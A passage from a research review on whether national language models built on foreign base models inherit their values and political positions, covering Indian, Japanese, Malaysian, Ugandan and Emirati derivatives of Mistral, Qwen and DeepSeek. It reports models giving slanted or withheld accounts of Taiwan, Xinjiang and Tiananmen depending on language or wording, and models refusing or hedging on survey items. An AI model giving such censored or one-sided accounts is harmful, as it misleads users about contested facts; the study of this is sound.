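Adaptation didn't reliably add knowledge of Indian culture either. On 46 questions about Indian customs, Gajendra scored 45% and Airavata 52%, compared with 57% for Llama 2. Aryabhatta scored three points higher than Gemma, while Sarvam-M scored two points lower than Mistral, a difference of about one question. The largest loss was on etiquette scenarios where the prompt named India but didn't state the rule. Mistral got 61% of the 29 Indian scenarios right and Sarvam-M got 35%. For example, Sarvam-M judged it acceptable for a guest to pass the salt with her left hand, which many Indians consider disrespectful. Sarvam-M may have lost knowledge of such norms,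 or it may have become more likely to call things acceptable, and accuracy alone can't distinguish the two.

#### What a full before-and-after test would need

These four pairs are close to the comparison needed here, because Agarwal and colleagues asked each base model and its derivative the same value questions in both the old language and the new one. But they tested the instruction-tuned version of each base, and developers often start from the version before instruction tuning, so the two models in a pair may differ in their general fine-tuning as well as their Indian training. Agarwal and colleagues argue that the comparison is still fair for knowledge, because instruction tuning adds no factual knowledge. That argument doesn't apply to opinions, which Bhatia and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning can change.

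The scores also compare each model with a national public rather than with its base model, so they don't show how often a model and its base agree. A full test would compare the derivative with the exact checkpoint that the developer adapted and measure how often the two give the same answer to each question in English, Hindi and a language not used in the adaptation, such as Korean. It would also include a control derivative trained on neutral Hindi text.

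### Comparisons that leave out the base

Agarwal and colleagues also asked 115 Indian participants to write short texts about a favourite food, festival and public figure, and an email asking their boss for leave. Some wrote unaided, and the others received suggestions from GPT-4o, from Sarvam-M, or from Sarvam-M with an instruction that the user was Indian.

For foods and public figures, 92% of Sarvam-M's first suggestions were not Indian, including pizza, sushi and Oprah Winfrey. For festivals, it typically suggested Diwali where GPT-4o suggested Christmas, but when one participant chose India's Independence Day, Sarvam-M proposed a barbecue. When it was told that the user was Indian, all its first suggestions were Indian, but its descriptions remained generic, such as "spices that tell a story". Essays written with Sarvam-M were slightly more similar to unaided Indian writing than those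 written with GPT-4o (0.575 against 0.559).

This is good evidence that a national model can give its users foreign defaults. It doesn't show where those defaults came from, because no one wrote with Mistral's help. GPT-4o comes from a different developer, so inheritance doesn't explain its resemblance to Sarvam-M.

*Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) is a wider study with a similar limitation. It defines a *sovereign* model as one that a domestic institution develops with local data and presents as a national alternative to the dominant English-centred models. The study tested ten models in English, French, Chinese, Korean, Thai and Norwegian. Each language had 100 to 227 multiple-choice questions about the corresponding country, drawn from sources such as citizenship tests and school exams.

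Alibaba's Qwen2-72B scored highest in Chinese, at 85.3%, but the other national and regional models fared worse. GPT-4o beat the Korean model HyperClovaX by 16 points in Korean and the Thai model Typhoon by 27 points in Thai. On Norwegian questions, a Swedish-built Nordic model scored far below GPT-4o, Mistral and Qwen.

Model size explains much of this. Typhoon and the Nordic model are both 8-billion-parameter derivatives of Llama 3, and GPT-4o was a leading commercial system. The fair comparison is with the small Llama 3, which Chae and colleagues included. Even that comparison would measure the models' knowledge, not their values. Each country's questions were asked only in its own language, so it is also unclear how much the scores reflect knowledge of Thailand and how much they reflect skill in Thai.

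In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested newer regional models, including two Japanese ones (LLM-jp and Swallow), two Korean ones and the Southeast Asian SEA-LION. They recruited more than 700 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, who filled in two value questionnaires and answered realistic questions about matters such as family duties, which gave much richer data than a standard survey. Without cultural instructions, the models matched the communities poorly. Telling them to answer from within the culture helped all types of model, including regional ones, but a random subset of the community still matched the whole much better.

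However, the study has no matched pair of a regional model and its base. As their full names show, the regional models Swallow and SEA-LION come from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, respectively. Yao and colleagues tested neither base. They did test Qwen3.5-397B, but it is nearly 15 times the size of SEA-LION, so size alone could explain any difference between them.

Yao and colleagues analyzed English answers when the models had no cultural instruction and mostly local-language answers when they did. An improvement could therefore come from the instruction, the language or both, except in Singapore, where both sets of answers were in English.

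### Chinese models that answer like Americans

Even a perfect match between a derivative and its American base would be weak evidence of inheritance if models without an American base gave the same answers. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared ten models from American companies with ten from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Moonshot, and found that the two groups largely gave the same answers. The larger Chinese developers pretrain their own models, so an American base can't explain those models' answers.

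Haslett and colleagues gave each model a 36-item questionnaire about moral concerns such as care, loyalty and purity, and 19 World Values Survey items on whether acts such as divorce or euthanasia can be justified. They used English and Chinese versions, with and without a stated nationality, and repeated every condition 20 times. They standardised each person's and each model's ratings so that only relative emphasis counted, then measured how similar the patterns were.

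All the models were more similar to Americans than to Chinese people. On the survey items, the gap was about 0.30 on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, and it was only 0.03 smaller for models from Chinese developers. The prompt had a larger effect: the paper's regression implies that switching from English to Chinese narrowed the gap by about 0.08, and that changing the stated nationality from American to Chinese narrowed it by nearly the same amount. Five models, including two Chinese ones, refused some items every time, so the main analysis of this survey excludes them.

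On the moral questionnaire, the average Chinese answer was slightly more similar to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese people's. Part of the models' apparent American tilt may therefore come from how the human answers are spread out. Haslett and colleagues found that the tilt was much larger in every model than in the Chinese average, so this spread can't explain all of it.

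They suggest three speculative causes. About half of the text on the web is in English, so any developer who needs a lot of text will train on much that English speakers wrote. Some developers may also train on the output of American models. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of this, and DeepSeek's model has sometimes identified itself as GPT-4. Finally, most developers train their models to avoid harm, and avoiding harm is close to the questionnaire's idea of care, which Americans emphasised more than Chinese respondents did.

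The third explanation has the most direct support, but most of the tilt has some other source. Leaving out the care items reduced the gap between the two countries by only about a third (0.056 out of 0.175).

The Indian models raise a fourth possibility, that machine-translated English instructions bring in Western content during adaptation. In English, Krutrim-2 tilts towards the United States by 0.11, the same as Sarvam-M. If Agarwal and colleagues are right that an Indian company pretrained Krutrim-2 from scratch, its tilt repeats the Chinese result on a smaller scale.

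These results are compatible with inheritance, and Sarvam-M probably did get much of its outlook from Mistral, which presumably got it from the web and from its own fine-tuning. But the Chinese results suggest that a ministry that paid for its own pretraining to escape American defaults could spend a great deal and still end up with similar answers.

Researchers could isolate the effect of the base model by giving the same local training to two base models that answer opinion questions differently and checking whether the difference persists, as Christian and colleagues did with reward models. The Indian models allow only the reverse comparison, since Airavata and Gajendra share a base model but had different training.

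### What survey items leave out

A survey asks a model to choose from fixed options, and many models avoid choosing. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (Dang, Kieu and Masud, 2026) tested three small models on World Values Survey questions. Llama refused 10% of the questions when told to act as a person from a given country, and 30% when the prompt described that country's values in detail. 40% of Qwen's answers were 5 or 6 on a ten-point scale. A study that discards such responses, or counts them as moderate opinions, partly measures safety training.

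Dang and colleagues therefore rewrote the questions as practical choices. The question of how important religion is, for example, became whether the model would support a company's plan to replace religious holidays with elective ones. They then compared the probabilities of the two answers. All three models scored as more secular and more favourable to self-expression than under direct questioning, so a model's place on the map depends on how the researcher asks. The scenarios aren't clearly more accurate, though. When 65 Vietnamese people answered both versions, their answers matched to a statistically significant degree for only six of the ten values.

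The distances on Agarwal and colleagues' map are less precise than they look. To get a valid answer to every question, the researchers told the models not to abstain and gave extra formatting instructions to those that followed prompts poorly. A base model and its derivative may therefore have received different prompts.

Even in people, general statements of value also predict concrete judgments badly. Yao and colleagues used each participant's questionnaire to predict which of two values they would put first in a given situation. The predictions were right about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The same people favoured conformity over independence on questions of law and social justice but strongly favoured independence on questions about their own life choices. A national model that perfectly matched its public's questionnaire answers could still give advice about marriage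 or work that few people there would accept.

Identical answers can rest on different values, too. A Singaporean and a Chinese participant both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation, but the Singaporean cared about accuracy and the Chinese participant about public order. If a base model and its derivative gave the same verdict for different reasons like these, a survey would show no change.

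Using a national average as the target creates further problems. In Yao and colleagues' data, the average difference between demographic groups within a country was 0.306, nearly as large as the 0.354 between countries. A model placed exactly at India's point on the map might represent neither a young woman in Mumbai nor an old farmer in Bihar. The Pew comparison uses the full spread of answers to avoid this problem, but it treats a model's uncertainty as if it were disagreement between people. A model that puts nearly all its probability on the answer that military rule is bad scores poorly against a divided public, regardless of why it favors that answer.

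The military-rule question also shows why a poor score isn't always a failure. To match the survey, an Indian model would have to favour military rule about half the time. The Indian government answers to an elected parliament and would be unlikely to welcome such a model.

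## Political answers in models built on Chinese base models

Chinese and American models give much the same answers to value surveys, so those answers in a derivative model could have come from almost anywhere. Questions about Taiwan, Xinjiang or the Communist Party are more useful for tracing inheritance. Many Chinese developers train their models to answer these in a distinctive way, and a Japanese company that adapts such a model has little reason to train it to give the same answers. If the derivative gives them anyway, they probably came from the base model.

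*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared DeepSeek-R1 with several other models, most of them Western, on 100 questions about subjects sensitive in China and 100 about American politics. DeepSeek-R1's answers differed from the other models' in all ten Chinese categories but not significantly on the American questions. Answers from a copy of DeepSeek-R1 hosted by Amazon didn't differ from the other models' on either set, so results can depend on who runs the model. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) found the same contrast in a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, which complied with 96% of requests involving harmless political claims and 18% of those involving claims critical of China. Claude Opus 5 complied with 70% and 83%, respectively.

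Chinese regulation explains much of this. Ito and Takaguchi (2025), in *Exporting Ideologies via AI?*, describe the tests for chatbots offered to the public in China. A model must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it isn't supposed to answer and no more than 5% of those it is.

Political answers from models built on Chinese base models differ less from those of Western models in Chinese than in other languages, because state media in the training data also makes Western models more favourable to the Chinese government when prompted in Chinese. An official Chinese position that appears in a Japanese or Malay answer is therefore better evidence that the model inherited it from its base model.

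### Missing knowledge, refusals and slanted accounts

If a derivative gives a poor answer about the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings, it may have inherited any of three problems from its base model. It may lack the facts because the base model never learned them. Chinese rules call for developers to discard any source with more than 5% illegal or harmful content, and they exclude Wikipedia, which China blocks. The derivative may instead have the facts but tend to refuse to give them. Or it may answer with a slanted account that omits or plays down whatever the government dislikes.

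| What persists | Likely source | Expected pattern across languages | Expected effect of adaptation to Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Gaps in the pretraining text | The fact is absent everywhere, or present only where some language's texts supplied it | New text may supply the fact in Japanese |
| Refusal habit | Fine-tuning | Stock replies in many languages, most reliably in those the developer trained | Refusals may stop in Japanese and continue in Chinese |
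| Slanted account | Pretraining text, fine-tuning or both | Strongest in Chinese if text is the source; strongest in the trained languages if fine-tuning is | Slant fades on subjects that the new data covers |

Comparing a model's answers across languages and wordings separates the first row from the others. If a fact appears in the answer to one version of a question but is left out of another, the model hasn't lost it.

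Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt show in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* that a model can give a slanted answer without refusing the question. They asked popular models the same open questions, with identical grammar and meaning, in the Simplified characters used in mainland China and the Traditional characters used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. When asked about the Uyghurs in Simplified characters, ChatGPT described their music and festivals and mentioned "some tense relations" with Han people. In Traditional characters, it described surveillance, camps and genocide. Every model they tested showed some such bias. OpenAI had no evident reason to train ChatGPT on party positions, so the bias probably comes from censored text on mainland websites that was included in the training data.

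Refusals can also fall while slant increases. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, wrote 32 questions on subjects sensitive in China and paired each with a similar Western one, such as Tiananmen Square with the Kent State shootings. Over three generations of one Chinese model family, refusals fell from 25% to zero while the score for official framing rose to its maximum, so counting only refusals would have suggested an improvement. The framing scores are rough, because a single AI judge assigned them and AI judges agreed with a human only 54% to 57% of the time on a related task.

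### How the base models vary by language

DeepSeek-R1's political training also affects its answers in languages that were probably not its main target. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored and three other models did not. When they translated the prompts with GPT-4o, R1 censored 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81.3% in Korean and 61.2% in Farsi. Most of the English censorship therefore carries over to these languages. The study can't show that R1 censors more in English than in Farsi, because it only used prompts that R1 censored in English and so left out any that R1 censors only in Farsi.

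Nearly all the censored replies were stock statements of the official position, such as that Taiwan has belonged to China since ancient times, and outright refusals were rare. The statements resemble a refusal habit more than a slanted account, because R1 gave them without its usual reasoning and instead of an answer. R1 is unlikely to have learned such phrases from Farsi websites, so the habit probably spread from training in other languages, unless DeepSeek also trained the habit in Farsi. Even the Farsi figure is far higher than the rate at which most edited facts transferred between scripts in Ifergan and colleagues' experiments, though the models and methods were very different.

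Four newer models vary much more by language in a test by CEIAS, a think tank in Bratislava. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026) tested the models with 40 questions about each of 36 countries and Taiwan. Some answers changed the subject from the country to Chinese policy. For example, when asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 began with Australia and moved on to the leadership of the Communist Party. The table gives the share of answers in which such material replaced much or all of the real answer, for the ten topics where this was most common.

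| Model | Asked in English | Asked in Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |

GLM-5 answered most of these questions in English, so it evidently can answer them, and its Mandarin failures are a matter of habit. An English-only test would therefore wrongly suggest that an unchanged copy of GLM-5 is almost free of political training. The exact rates are less certain because Claude scored the answers, each question ran once per language, and the hosting service may have switched model versions during the four weeks between the English and Mandarin runs.

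Alibaba's Qwen models sometimes show the reverse pattern and are more restrictive in English than in Chinese. Willison (2024) reported a test in which Qwen 2 refused over 80% less often in Chinese than in English. Lingua Sinica's *Alibaba's AI Bias Problem* describes a later Qwen model being asked whether negative foreign opinion threatens China's security. The Chinese and Danish answers openly discussed how the state manages opinion, while the English answer followed the official line more closely.

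The most detailed comparison comes from the China Media Project, a research group, and was funded by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency. In *Guided Intelligence*, Colville, Yang and colleagues tested models from ten companies and found that Qwen3 defended the Chinese government's Xinjiang policy in English but cited criticism from Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch in Thai and Hindi. Fine-tuning that covered English thoroughly and Thai barely at all would explain this better than uneven access to facts, because a model should be able to draw on such criticism at least as easily in English as in Thai.

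Their results for DeepSeek also suggest that the official slant comes from fine-tuning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental model related to R1 but trained without the usual supervised fine-tuning, showed almost no slant, while a later version of R1 was among the most slanted.

### Japanese derivatives questioned in Chinese

Ito and Takaguchi measured what four Japanese models built on Qwen had kept from it. They gave 300 questions to these four models, as well as to 17 Chinese models and four of Meta's Llama models. The questions came from a set that a Chinese standards institute and Fudan University published to test models against the new rules. A program searched each answer for phrases such as "I cannot answer", which counted as a refusal, or "As an AI language model", which counted as a reservation.

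The Chinese models refused or expressed a reservation 40.7% of the time, the derivatives 11.7% and the Llama models 5.8%. The 11.7% is an average across four derivatives that differed widely, with two at 0%, one at 11% and one at 35.7%.

Any cautious model might refuse many of the questions, such as one about how to use false information and inflammatory rhetoric to win support for Uyghur independence. Llama 2 13B, which has no Chinese base, refused 21.3% of the questions, nearly twice the rate of the derivative that refused 11%. That derivative's refusals could therefore come from ordinary safety training. Naseh and colleagues had a similar problem with an older set of questions about China, because an OpenAI model also refused 83% of them.

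The keyword count can also miss inherited answers. One reply from the derivative that scored 11% states that Taiwan is an inseparable part of China and that the Chinese government opposes separatism. A reply from the one that scored 35.7% calls the Uyghur independence movement illegal and violent. Neither reply contains a refusal phrase in the paper's translation, so the program would have counted both as ordinary answers. These replies are better evidence of inheritance than the percentages, because general safety training is unlikely to teach a Japanese model the Chinese government's positions.

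Ito and Takaguchi don't name the derivatives, so readers can't compare each one with its base model. For example, the 35.7% rate of one derivative is about 55% of its base model's rate if the base was Qwen 14B (64.7%), but about 80% if it was Qwen 2.5 32B (44.7%).

The two zeros are just as hard to interpret. Ito and Takaguchi read the answers and confirmed that much of the political character was gone. All four derivatives had continued pretraining on Japanese text, so that step alone can't explain why two kept some of that character and two apparently didn't. The two models with zeros may have started from versions of Qwen fresh from pretraining, which would have had few refusals to lose. If they did start with Qwen's refusals, the result is more interesting, because the researchers asked every question in Chinese and told the models to answer in Chinese. Training in Japanese would then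 have removed refusals in Chinese, a language it didn't target.

For the same reason, the 35.7% figure doesn't show how these models would answer a Japanese customer. A derivative model could still refuse questions in Chinese but answer the same questions freely in Japanese.

### Derivatives questioned in their users' languages

Colville and colleagues tested a model from the Japanese company Abeja, which builds on Qwen2.5 and has received a grant from Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. They asked it in Japanese about human rights violations in Xinjiang, and it briefly listed the allegations alongside the Chinese government's denials. In one reply it described itself as a product of Alibaba Cloud and added, "I am inclined to support the official position of the Chinese government." After several attempts, it also produced an answer in Chinese.

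The model's account of the islands that Japan and China both claim depended on which name the question used. When the question used only the Japanese name, Senkaku, the answer acknowledged that Japan occupies them. When the researchers added the Chinese name, Diaoyu, the answer claimed that the islands had been Chinese since ancient times. Both questions were in Japanese, so the name determined which of its two accounts the model gave. Bandarkar and colleagues found a similar effect with facts, which models recall better when a name is written as it was in the training text.

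These results are qualitative. The researchers looked for signs such as official slogans and one-sided selections of facts, but they don't report how often each appeared. They repeated a question three times only if they had doubts about the first answer. They also don't report Qwen2.5's own answers to the Japanese questions, so the Abeja case shows that official positions can remain in a derivative model but not how much the adaptation weakened them.

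Answers were more mixed from NurAI, a Malaysian chatbot for Muslim users that Zetrix AI built on DeepSeek V3 with help from DeepSeek's staff. On some subjects sensitive in China, it gave the official position in English but a more balanced account with Western news sources in Malay and Indonesian. However, its Malay and Indonesian answers about China's international reputation were entirely positive. In Malay, it also declined to recommend any Uyghur cultural exchange programme.

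A small change of wording could matter as much as a change of language. An English question about Taiwan's history "as its own country" got a balanced answer, but the same question with "its" misspelled as "it's" got the official position. Colville and colleagues think the error made the model revert to DeepSeek's training. The difference could also be chance, but either way the model was able to give a balanced history of Taiwan.

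The adaptation clearly changed other answers. When asked in English about Malaysia's and Indonesia's stance on gay rights, NurAI emphasised the suffering of gay people, but in Malay and Indonesian it urged them to turn towards Allah. When a user who identified as gay asked how to protect their rights, it said in both English and Malay that this was impermissible under Islam. So the new norms appeared in the English answer to the second question but not the first. NurAI also cites news articles, including some from Indonesian papers that have agreements with Chinese state media, and part of its slant may come from these articles rather than its weights.

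Adaptation can also add slant. A model that a university in the United Arab Emirates built on Qwen2.5 described abuses in Emirati-run prisons in Yemen when asked in English, but called the same information unreliable when asked in Arabic. Alibaba had little reason to teach Qwen the Emirati position, so this difference probably arose during adaptation. Researchers who looked only for differences between languages could wrongly conclude that the model inherited it from Qwen.

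Uganda's Sunflower is a simpler example of a model inheriting answers from its base model. According to *Sunflower* (2026), its developers adapted Qwen 3 to the country's languages. When the China Media Project asked the model in Luganda what it was, it answered that it was Alibaba's Qwen-3. It can't have learned this from Luganda websites. The answer most likely comes from Alibaba's fine-tuning and carried over to a language that the Ugandan developers added later. A product name carries over easily, though, so this example doesn't show that political positions carry over equally well.

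### Distillation and attempts at removal

A developer can also train one model on another's answers, which is called *distillation*. DeepSeek made six small models this way by training existing Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 samples from R1. Naseh and colleagues gave these six models the same 10,030 prompts, all of which R1 had censored. Each small model censored between 15 and 30 of the prompts (0.15% to 0.30%).

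*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites the paper for the claim that R1's censorship transfers to models distilled from it, but these figures show that it hardly transferred. DeepSeek chose the training samples to teach reasoning, and they may have included very little politics. The comparison also leaves out the original Qwen and Llama models, so the Qwen results don't show how much of Qwen's original behavior the training removed.

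The count covers refusals and stock statements, so it would miss a slanted account. Colville and colleagues tested models that the Californian company Bespoke Labs had built from Qwen and DeepSeek, and found slant in most of them. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* presents a 2026 test by the company CTGT as evidence against inheritance. In the test, CTGT trained a new model on answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash. CTGT sells work on the inner workings of models, so an independent replication would be valuable.

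Direct retraining also gives mixed results. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes versions of R1 that developers fine-tuned on factual answers to the questions it had avoided. These versions refused less and kept their ability to reason. Willison likewise reported that some derivatives of Qwen 2 seemed largely free of its political tendencies. But none of the retrained models that Colville and colleagues examined had lost the official slant entirely. Both findings can be right, because a model that stops refusing may still give answers that follow the official account.

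### Why inheritance is partial

Further training sometimes removes the base model's political training, but not always. NurAI gives balanced answers in Malay on subjects where it gives the official position in English, and R1's retrained versions no longer refuse. But a Japanese derivative condemns Uyghur independence as illegal, and Abeja's model sides with the Chinese government in Japanese.

More plausibly, training changes answers on the topics its data covers and leaves many others unchanged. Zetrix trained NurAI on material from Islamic scholars, and the model's answers on sexuality changed accordingly, but a stray apostrophe was enough to bring back the official position on Taiwan. Japanese web text presumably contains a good deal about the Senkaku Islands, but much less of it uses the Chinese name, which would explain why Abeja's model gave the Japanese account only when the prompt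 used the Japanese name.

In most of these cases the model still had the facts but had inherited a tendency to withhold them or to prefer one account. That tendency depended on the language, the topic and sometimes a single word. Its survival in a new language is evidence that fine-tuned habits can spread, but does little to show whether the model stores political beliefs once for all languages. To test that, researchers would need to compare a derived model with its exact base, as with the Indian models. They would also need to count refusals, stock statements and omitted facts separately, because retraining can remove the refusals but leave the omissions.
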